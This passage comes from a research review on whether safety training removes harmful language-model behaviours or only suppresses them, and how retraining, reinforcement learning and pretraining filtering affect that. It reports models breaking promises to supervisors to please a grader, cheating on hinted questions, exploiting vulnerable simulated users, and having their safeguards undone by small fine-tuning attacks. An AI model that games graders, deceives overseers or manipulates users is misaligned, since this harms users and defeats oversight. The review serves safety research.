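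A rival explanation is that training on harmful data damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on such data while forcing it to preserve the answers it gives when playing other personas. If the assistant still turned malicious, reweighting could occur without this damage.

### Why one weight affects so many behaviours

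Unlike the formula for ideal training, a mixture of characters can explain why training on one request changes answers to another. If the same character writes phishing emails, malware and threats, evidence against that character from one kind of request makes all three outputs rarer. Safety training should therefore carry over to requests it never included, except where the prompt itself is strong evidence for a different character.

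The same property makes the change easy to reverse. Suppose a bad persona has a weight of one in a million and each harmful training example provides 0.1 nats of evidence for it. About 138 examples would bring the persona to even odds, however many kinds of harm it is capable of. Then 69 good examples of the same strength would bring it back down to about 1 in 1,000. Neither change requires the model to learn or forget how the persona behaves.

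Wang and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although that advice was unrelated to programming.

Some reversals may be slower than they look, and it is less clear how long they last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

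Rewarding good behaviour in one field can also improve behaviour in others. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good traits only in conversations about health. The model still did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. In a separate test with conversations from many fields, rewarding general helpfulness instead of good traits produced no significant improvement, so the effect depended on what was rewarded and not just on the subject of the conversations. These results are consistent with a change in the Assistant's character, but the researchers did not examine the model's internals to check.

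On the mixture account, imitation, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning could all lower a harmful persona's weight while leaving its abilities intact. The account therefore supports the view that safety training only makes harmful behaviour rarer, even when the training doesn't use reinforcement learning.

### Tendencies that no character had

If heavy reinforcement learning creates new tendencies, a mixture of pretrained characters will explain less and less of what models do. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. The best evidence for this concern involves reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

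Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

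| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend for trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Late versions sided with the grader more often, but their choices between users, company leaders and EU law changed much less. The trend was clear on some programming tests and weak or uncertain on others.

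It is hard to say whether reinforcement learning created this tendency. Pretraining text contains many students who write what the examiner wants to read, and reinforcement learning might only have made the model more likely to act like one. The early version already responded somewhat to the grader's supposed preferences, but it had also been through some reinforcement learning. Running the test on the base model would help show whether the tendency was there before any reinforcement learning.

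If reinforcement learning can create new tendencies, safety training might give a model an aversion to harm that no pretrained character had. It might also teach the model to behave well only when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Late versions of o3 kept their promise 91% of the time when they held one belief about the grader and 13% of the time when they held the other, so changing that belief was enough to bring out latent promise-breaking.

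## Whether further training brings suppressed behaviour back

The third route in premise 4 is further training, which anyone who downloads a model can do. Qi and colleagues showed that training on 100 harmful examples can undo most of a chat model's safety training. Developers can also weaken a model's safety by accident when they train it on harmless data. But a model that starts writing phishing emails after further training may be recovering an old behaviour or learning a new one, and its answers look the same in both cases.

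### The elasticity hypothesis

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to pull a model back towards the distribution it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They start from the fact that learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by fitting the largest datasets best.

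Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data and D₃ a little new data. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both D₁ and D₂ less well, but D₂ suffers more:

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of loss on D₁

The formula leaves out a constant factor. If pretraining used a million documents and safety training a thousand, new data would erode what the model learned from safety training roughly a thousand times faster than what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

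The theorem assumes that one model fits all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in turn. It also assumes a particular statistical shape for each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. Its result depends on the size of a dataset, regardless of whether the content is harmful, so a bad habit learned from a few thousand examples should be just as fragile as a habit of refusing.

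In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of each of three Llama models during fine-tuning. They then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones, and vice versa. Imitating an earlier snapshot gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 1%. The earlier snapshots' answers may have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to revert towards their pretrained behaviour.

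In another experiment, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training started out safest, but they lost that safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Because the unsafe examples taught the models to be unsafe, the experiment cannot distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning from those examples.

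Fine-tuning on harmless data is a cleaner test. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each would change the weights. After training on the strongest examples, 18.4% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded, compared with 5.8% after training on medium-strength examples and 2.1% before any fine-tuning. The strongest examples also left the model's output distribution closer to the pretrained model's (KL divergence 0.14, compared with 0.18 for medium examples) and further from the safety-trained model's (0.25, compared with 0.17). LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

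Elasticity predicts this, but the loss of chat style could also explain it. Many of the strongest examples were questions with very short answers, while the safety-trained models tend to answer at length. Training on short answers could therefore bring a model closer to its base model even if the size of the safety dataset had no effect. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the strongest examples push the weights back towards their pretrained values. They found a weak tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call this evidence preliminary.

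### Rebound without a pull towards pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a different formula for how the probability of a safe answer changes during SFT. In its simplest form, for a single choice of opening token, the change is proportional to a(1 − a) times the sum of two forces, where a is the current probability of a safe answer:

rebound = −a · C_safe + (1 − a) · C_harm

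drive = (overlap of the new data with the model's safe answers) − (overlap with its harmful answers)

C_safe measures how concentrated the model's safe answers are on a few openings. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of those openings. It equals 1 if every safe answer begins with "Sorry" and 0.25 if safe answers are spread evenly over four openings. C_harm is the same quantity for harmful answers.

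Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with "Sorry", and its harmful answers are spread evenly over ten openings. The rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If the new training data consist of the same harmful answers, the drive adds −0.1, for a total of −0.99. With four equally common refusals instead of one, the rebound shrinks to −0.215 and the total to −0.315, so safety falls about a third as fast. Huang and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in controlled experiments that varied the diversity of the safety data. A model that has learned a single stock refusal may therefore be especially easy to retrain.

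Pretraining does not appear in the formula. The rebound pushes against whatever the model currently does most, so a mostly harmful model should be easy to push back towards safety. Huang and colleagues also predict that a model will relearn safe behaviour faster than it first learned it, even after other training has made that behaviour rare. They observed this with safety training, emergent misalignment and the tone of generated text. A pull towards pretraining would not by itself explain why the second round of safety training is faster than the first. The formula holds only for small updates and assumes that training on one text affects the predictions for others in a roughly stable way.

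### Two faulty models

Neither theory predicts whether reinforcement learning suppresses a behaviour more or less durably than imitation does. The most direct evidence comes from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They built two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and tried several ways of suppressing each fault.

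The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher has confirmed option E, or a piece of code that appears to give the correct answer. In training, the hints always pointed to a wrong option and the model learned to follow them. Of the questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered correctly without a hint, the share it switched to the wrong option when given one rose from 26.1% to 70.3%. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 19.8% to 71.9%.

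The second organism has a much broader fault. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered. For example, when a user said they were bored, it suggested taking expired medicine. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions as misaligned.

The remedy for the cheating model could target the fault directly. It used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The broad fault has no trigger like these hints, so the researchers used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by another model. They judged each method by how much it reduced the fault, whether that reduction lasted after further training, and whether the model kept its general abilities. The further training used either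 the data that had caused the fault or 6,000 ordinary solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

### Starting partway through a bad answer

Besides SFT and GRPO, He and colleagues tested their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). It applies the idea behind recovery training, that a model should practise recovering from bad answers as well as avoiding them.

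The researchers first collect bad answers from the faulty model and may give it a short round of SFT. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt from the beginning, as in ordinary GRPO, and also continues the stored bad answers from randomly chosen points. If a stored answer has begun to recommend expired medicine, the model might continue it eight times, and a continuation that switches to sensible advice scores higher than one that keeps recommending the medicine. The score covers only the new text. The method compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point, so that easy prompts, on which the model already behaves well, do not outweigh the training signal from hard ones.

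Prefix-SFT uses the same partial bad answers as PEARL, but without reinforcement learning. It follows each one with a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer for the model to imitate.

### Retraining the broad fault

After suppressing the broad fault in GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues trained the models on the insecure code again. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after increasing amounts of retraining. The last column shows the share after three passes through the same 6,000 examples.

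| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO, after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL, after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Original model, without the fault or the safety data | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |

Misalignment was about the same after SFT as after GRPO, but it then rose by 11 percentage points in the SFT case and only about 3 in the GRPO case. The simple reweighting argument does not predict that the effects of reinforcement learning would outlast those of imitation.

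The short round of SFT does not explain GRPO's durability either. In a separate comparison, GRPO without SFT began at 0.25% and reached 3.2% after 18,000 examples. With 24 samples per prompt instead of eight, it reached 1.5%. The counts are small, since each rate comes from 800 answers and 1.5% is 12 of them. PEARL with the same total of 24 samples ended at 0.12%, or one answer in 800, so more sampling does not fully explain its advantage.

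One possible reason is that GRPO penalises the model's own bad answers, while SFT only shows it good ones. Nearly a third of the model's answers were misaligned at the start, so GRPO had many to penalise. GRPO also scored every attempt, which may be richer feedback than 500 fixed answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but partial bad answers were not enough on their own, since the misalignment rate under Prefix-SFT still climbed to 12.5%.

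GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and judged the final answers, so models trained with GRPO and PEARL might have learned to give answers that this particular judge rated highly. He and colleagues checked this by using other models as judges. With a large Qwen model as judge, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 13.3% for SFT, 6.5% for GRPO and 0.5% for PEARL. With the original judge, on 48 questions not used in training, the rates were 10.4%, 5.9% and 2.0%. The order was the same in both tests. It was less clear for the smaller Qwen3-8B, where plain GRPO and a variant called SFT-Self both kept misalignment near or below 1–2%.

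### A control that never had the fault

The last row of the table matters most for deciding whether the fault was latent. He and colleagues label the model in that row only "Base", but it is almost certainly GPT-OSS-20B before they gave it the fault. Its alignment score before retraining was 83, the same as the original model's. Retraining on 18,000 insecure examples lowered the score to 26.5%, close to the 29.5% that the same data produced when the researchers first created the organism.

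The models that once had the fault were harder to corrupt than the original model. The original model reached 13.3% misalignment after 2,000 examples, while the SFT model needed between 12,000 and 18,000 to reach that level. Taken at face value, this would mean that even SFT had removed the fault.

But the comparison is not quite fair, because the original model had never seen the 500 safety questions. Safety training may make any model slower to learn from insecure code, whether or not it still has an old fault. A better control would give the original model the same safety training before the insecure code. If that model stayed close to zero while the SFT model climbed to 14.8%, the fault would have been latent after all. Without this control, the figures measure how durable each method is, but not whether any of them removed the fault.

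Ordinary training on mathematics and programming did not bring the broad fault back. In the SFT model, misalignment fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. But the fault came from fine-tuning, whereas a model learns to write phishing emails mainly in pretraining. If Ji and colleagues are right, this makes the fault easier to suppress for good, because pretraining pulls the model away from it. A harmful ability learned from thousands of pretraining documents might return much more readily, so the results for PEARL may not apply to it.

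### Cheating on multiple-choice questions

With the narrow fault, GRPO lost its advantage over SFT. Retraining GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples of cheating raised the cheating rate from 5.9% to 35.5% in the SFT model and from 6.6% to 36.3% in the GRPO model. Prefix-SFT did no better, at 35.4%. PEARL did clearly better, but its suppression was hardly durable, as the rate still rose from 2.0% to 21.8%. The comparison included no untouched model retrained the same way, so it is again hard to say how much of the rise was suppressed behaviour returning.

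SFT sometimes holds up better than PEARL. In Qwen3-4B, both methods left cheating at about 7.5% after 500 examples, but SFT did better after 2,000. He et al. attribute this to the training data, which directly taught the model to ignore misleading hints. When developers know exactly what triggers a fault, good examples of the correct response may matter more than the algorithm.

Further training on ordinary mathematics and programming had mixed effects. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% after GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. This could be the suppressed fault returning towards the organism's 70.3%. But the original GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat, so the models may instead have been drifting back towards that rate, as elasticity would predict.

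The methods also affected the models' other abilities differently, and a low cheating rate can come from a model that no longer works well. Gradient-ascent unlearning, which lowers the probability of the bad training examples, reduced cheating in Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions with hints correctly. GRPO after brief SFT cut cheating to 1.3%, slightly below PEARL's 1.6%, but accuracy on ordinary questions was 40.8%, compared with 49.7% after PEARL.

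### When every sample misbehaves

GRPO without SFT failed on the cheating version of Qwen3-4B. The cheating rate stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. A short round of SFT before GRPO prevented this failure.

If every answer in a GRPO group follows the misleading hint, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing, just as it learns nothing from a group of refusals. If a model misbehaves with probability f on each try, the chance that all n samples misbehave is fⁿ. For n = 8, that is about 1 in 17,000 when f is 29.5%, but 89% when f is 98.5%. When f is 100%, drawing more samples doesn't help, because none of them contains better behaviour to reinforce.

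SFT does not have this problem because the good answers come from outside the model. PEARL partly avoids it too, since different starting points can lead to different continuations. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL reduced cheating to 1.6% without SFT beforehand.

Identical rewards cannot fully explain the Qwen3-4B result, though, because a model that received no training signal would have kept its accuracy, and this one lost nearly half of it. The reward scheme may have contributed to the loss. He and colleagues gave GRPO a reward of +1 for the right answer, −1 for the planted wrong answer and −0.2 for any other wrong answer. In a group with three planted answers and one different wrong answer, the average reward is −0.8, so the different wrong answer gets a positive advantage. GRPO could therefore have reinforced new mistakes. PEARL discarded such answers to avoid this.

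An earlier project from the same group reached almost the opposite conclusion about SFT and reinforcement learning. It gave models from three families one of three faults: following hints in grading code, following hints in question data, or deferring to a supposed expert. SFT removed 83% of the faulty behaviour on average. GRPO and a related method, PPO, removed 13% on average, and at most 1.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. In the training logs of every failed run, every sampled answer had an advantage of zero.

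Those organisms misbehaved 98.5% to 100% of the time, compared with about 70% for the later cheating models and 29.5% for the one with the broad fault. In GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO failed when the model cheated almost every time but worked when it cheated 70.3% of the time. This is good evidence that how often a model misbehaves explains much of the disagreement. However, the projects also used different questions, rewards and training settings, and plain GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B even at a rate of 71.9%.

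An average fault rate can also be misleading. If a model always cheats on 70% of questions and never on the rest, GRPO has no useful comparison on any question, whereas it has many if the model cheats 70% of the time on every question. Chance may matter too, because a single good answer early in training may be enough to start removing the behaviour. In the earlier project, GRPO removed 77% to 87% of the hint-following in Llama-3.2-3B in two runs and none of it in a third.

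The earlier project also found that cheating after SFT fell to about the level of models that had never had the fault, and described this as erasure. But the cleaned models could still relearn the fault faster than models that never had it, even if both behave similarly under ordinary prompts.

### When rarity protects a model

The same property that makes GRPO weak on a model that always misbehaves is an advantage on a model that almost never does. Later on-policy training cannot reinforce a harmful answer that the model never samples, even when the reward would favour it. A tiny residual probability of harmful behaviour therefore helps someone restore it with a fine-tuning dataset, but may be too small for on-policy training with a badly designed reward to bring it back.

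*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* tested this by training 11 chat models with GRPO on conversations with simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for short-sighted encouragement, such as agreeing that they should start smoking. The other half gave more sensible feedback. The paper measured harm by how much more the model encouraged gameable users than the others.

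In an environment where the model acted as a therapist, the larger chat models learned much less harmful behaviour than the smaller ones. To find out whether size or safety training protected them, the researchers trained the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Both learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. The protection therefore seems to come from the post-training that turned the base models into assistants. These chat models differ from their base models in more than safety training, so safety training may not be the only cause.

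A rough calculation shows how rarity could do this. Each run produced about 1,500 answers to gameable users. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, a run will produce about 15 harmful answers for GRPO to reinforce. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a run has only a 14% chance of producing any.

The protection depended heavily on the environment. When the model was an ordinary chatbot giving advice or discussing politics, larger models learned more harmful behaviour. The correlation between model size and harm was −0.84 in the therapist environment and +0.81 and +0.72 in the other two. In the advice environment, telling the model that it was a therapist was enough on its own to remove the correlation. The correlations came close to those of the original therapist environment only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing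 style. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding a clear warning that a user is vulnerable and at noticing and exploiting a user who only sounds eager for approval.

Good behaviour at the start of training doesn't guarantee protection either, because a behaviour can be too rare to show up in a test but still common enough for training to reinforce it. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model began the therapist training with no measurable difference in how it treated the two kinds of user, like the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Halfway through, its harmful behaviour rose sharply and overtook that of the smaller models.

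The training algorithm also affects whether suppressed behaviour returns. Earlier work with similar environments sampled 160 conversations at a time and trained only on the ten best and ten worst. If one of the 160 contains a harmful answer that a gameable user rates very highly, it enters the training set. GRPO compares just five answers to one prompt, so the same answer is less likely to dominate an update. SFT on harmful examples bypasses the protection entirely. Consistent with this, safety training in OpenAI's experiments protected o3-mini during on-policy training but did not protect GPT-4o when it learned from written examples.

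When the reward has nothing to do with safety, reinforcement learning may leave safety alone for another reason. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, apply the reweighting formula to RLVR with a KL penalty. They show that the rate of safe answers to a prompt can change by at most:

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here, s is how safe a kind of response is, g is how often it earns the reward, and the covariance and average are taken over the reference model's responses. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the rate of safe answers does not change.

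Further training makes unsafe behaviour more common on tasks where it succeeds more often than safe behaviour. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unsafe and β is 0.1. If safe and unsafe responses succeed equally often, ideal training leaves the unsafe share at 10%. If unsafe responses succeed 80% of the time and safe ones 50%, training multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by e³, or about 20, and the unsafe share grows to 69%.

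Cho and colleagues report that models trained with RLVR on mathematics or programming kept or improved their safety on five collections of harmful prompts while becoming better at reasoning. The theorem considers one prompt at a time, so it does not explain how mathematics training affects a model's response to a phishing request that never appears in that training. That effect depends on how training changes the weights the model uses for all prompts.

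### Safe behaviour can be suppressed too

If harmful behaviour can survive safety training, safe behaviour might also survive training that makes a model less safe. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that this happens in reasoning models. They studied several models trained on long worked solutions, which gave harmful answers much more often than ordinary chat models do. For instance, a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench.

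Changing the prompt brought back some of the safe behaviour. When Li and colleagues added examples of refusals, the model's rate of harmful answers fell to 23% on JailbreakBench and from 29% to 1% on AdvBench. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 92% to 81%, which suggested to the researchers that reasoning and safety were competing inside the model.

To test that idea, Li and colleagues disabled the parts of the network that mattered for reasoning but not for safety data. The model became much safer, whereas disabling a random 20% of the network made no difference. They conclude that reasoning training had masked the model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

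SafeReAct is a method designed to restore safe behaviour without losing the reasoning. It trains small add-ons in a few layers so that, on harmful requests, the model's internal activity resembles that of a version with its reasoning parts disabled. On reasoning problems, the add-ons keep the activity as it was. The training takes 300 steps and uses no example refusals.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after SafeReAct | School mathematics before | School mathematics after |
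|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

The rate of harmful answers was measured on JailbreakBench. SafeReAct also cut this rate for a medical model from 66% to 6%, while the model's score on a medical exam fell from 77% to 74%. The reasoning models still answered nearly all the harmless requests in a separate test, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

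The JailbreakBench rates in the table are weaker evidence than the AdvBench rates, because Li and colleagues chose how much of the network to disable by checking which setting was safest on JailbreakBench. The AdvBench rates were 0% or 1% for all four models. The target that the add-ons imitate also included a written reminder not to produce harmful content, which may account for some of the improvement.

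It is also unclear whether all of these models had safety behaviour to reactivate. Li and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-R1 versions did not start from safety-trained models. Any refusals hidden in them may have come from pretraining, since base models can already refuse. OpenThinker is a better test because it started from a chat model with safety training. Even there, showing that the old safety training survived would require the same kind of control as for a harmful behaviour, namely a similar reasoning model without that safety training. If the training survived in OpenThinker, the control should be harder to make safe with SafeReAct.

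## Changing what the model learns before reinforcement learning

If later training only changes how often a model gives answers it already has, developers could change the pretraining data so that it never learns the harmful ones. It should then be hard to get the model to do anything it never learned, whether by prompting or further training. Anything it did learn in pretraining, good or bad, should persist through later training.

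### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the effect of withholding knowledge from a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text about dangerous biology from the data for all but one. To find this text, they started with 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons, a relatively harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material. They then used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the papers.

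The strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and kept about half of them. Even the most thorough filtering increased training compute by less than 1%.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on the same subjects. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model never saw the four options together, and its answer was the option it gave the highest probability.

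| Model | Dangerous biology, options visible | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge on the harder version. They still beat guessing when given the options, perhaps by ruling out implausible ones. The unfiltered model had only a modest amount of knowledge for the filters to remove.

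O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. The two worked about equally well at first. The researchers then trained the models on the dangerous-biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the post-training safeguards. In earlier work, post-training safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

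Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. Those articles could hardly have taught a model about dangerous viruses, so the knowledge that came back must have been in the circuit-broken model all along.

### The closest thing to removal

A model trained on filtered data passes the relearning test almost by definition, apart from whatever the filter missed, because it is practically the comparison model that never had the knowledge. It also provides the control that most retraining experiments lack. When trained on the same papers, the circuit-broken models regained the knowledge much faster than the filtered models acquired it, which is good evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

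The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat. On one test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents about dangerous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. Filtering therefore also removed a good deal of harmless biology from the training data, and a model without that background may learn an advanced subject more slowly.

An attacker can still teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. The 305 million tokens amount to about one part in 1,800 of the original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, though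 nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

The main weakness of filtering appeared when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could still reason about passages on subjects missing from their training data. Circuit breaking made models much worse at answering these questions, so the two methods complement each other. An attack that combined retraining with a passage containing the answer worked on every model tested.

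The filtered models took the answer from the prompt, so this does not mean that they had latent knowledge. Someone who has the right passage may gain little from a model that repeats it. The risk is greater if the model can search for papers itself or explain them to a person who would not otherwise understand them.

### The safety gap

Refusal training and filtering reduce different parts of the risk. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measure both in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), using a simple product:

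effective dangerous capability = rate of complying with dangerous requests × accuracy on dangerous knowledge

The safety gap is the increase in this number when someone removes a model's safeguards. Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If a little retraining raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.665, a gap of 0.63. Filtering lowers accuracy instead. If accuracy were only 30%, the same retraining could raise the score no higher than 0.285, and most of that would come from guessing, which gets 25% of four-option questions right.

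Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They removed safeguards in several ways, including training the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The difference between the harmful knowledge models revealed with and without safeguards grew with model size. Fifty-one examples are enough to teach a model to comply but too few to teach it microbiology, so most of the knowledge in its answers must have come from earlier training. As models learn more, removing their refusals therefore exposes more harmful knowledge.

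The product is only a rough estimate of danger because it combines compliance on one set of questions with accuracy on another. It does not measure whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no benchmark that measures this directly, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

### Why tendencies are harder to filter

Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents, and a model cannot easily infer them from the rest of its training data. Deceit and cruelty, by contrast, appear throughout novels, news and history. Filtering out every lie would remove much of what people have written, and a model that understood what people want could probably still work out how to mislead them.

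O'Brien and colleagues looked for this difference in two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from earlier work. The developers of one had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its pretraining data. That model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to jailbreak with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a general tendency, such as being abusive or trying to help with any request. This fits their results, but the evidence on tendencies comes only from these two small models.

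Filtering might even backfire, because a model may need to recognise harm to avoid it. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace traced how Olmo 3 7B represents harmful requests across 39 versions saved between the start of pretraining and the end of post-training. For each version, they averaged the model's internal activity separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. They did this for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations.

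Differences in vocabulary let the directions separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even before the model had learned anything. Harmful requests tend to contain telltale words, and a network with random weights still responds differently to different words. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the requests, the early directions did much worse.

A better test is whether a direction can change the finished model's behaviour. Directions from the earliest versions either made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onward, in a first training stage of at least 900,000 steps, changed its refusal rate modestly but predictably. Directions from after SFT had a much stronger effect, and post-training also produced one of the largest shifts in the directions themselves. The model had therefore formed a usable representation of harm well before safety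 training, which then changed that representation considerably.

Pushing the finished model's activity towards harmfulness made it refuse more requests, in some cases almost all of them. Pushing the other way reduced refusals only a little. A strong signal of harm apparently makes the model refuse, so a filter that stopped it from learning this signal might weaken its refusals. Maruyama and Pace did not train a model without harmful text, so their test cannot establish this. Refusing is also only an indirect sign of how a model represents harm.

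Orgad and colleagues' models could still identify harmful requests after losing most of their ability to answer them, so a model that recognises harm need not be able to cause it. Ideally, a developer would filter instructions for making a weapon out of the training data but keep enough text about weapons for the model to know what to refuse.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also add good examples instead of removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI system chooses between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. In one version, about 1% of the training data was stories, articles and other invented texts about AI systems that behave well in such situations. These texts covered the situations in some of the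 scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the texts | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the advantage remained after identical SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time in the situations those examples covered, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. This is further evidence that bad behaviour in pretraining data need not make a model worse, and may make the behaviour easier to train away.

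But these models had not lost the tendency to misbehave, since the added texts did not protect them against emergent misalignment. If pretraining teaches a model many personas, good examples make the well-behaved ones more likely without removing the harmful ones. Changing the pretraining data may therefore also be reweighting tendencies, only earlier in training. In the tests, the models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. The tests also did not include reinforcement learning.

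### Values that last longer than refusals

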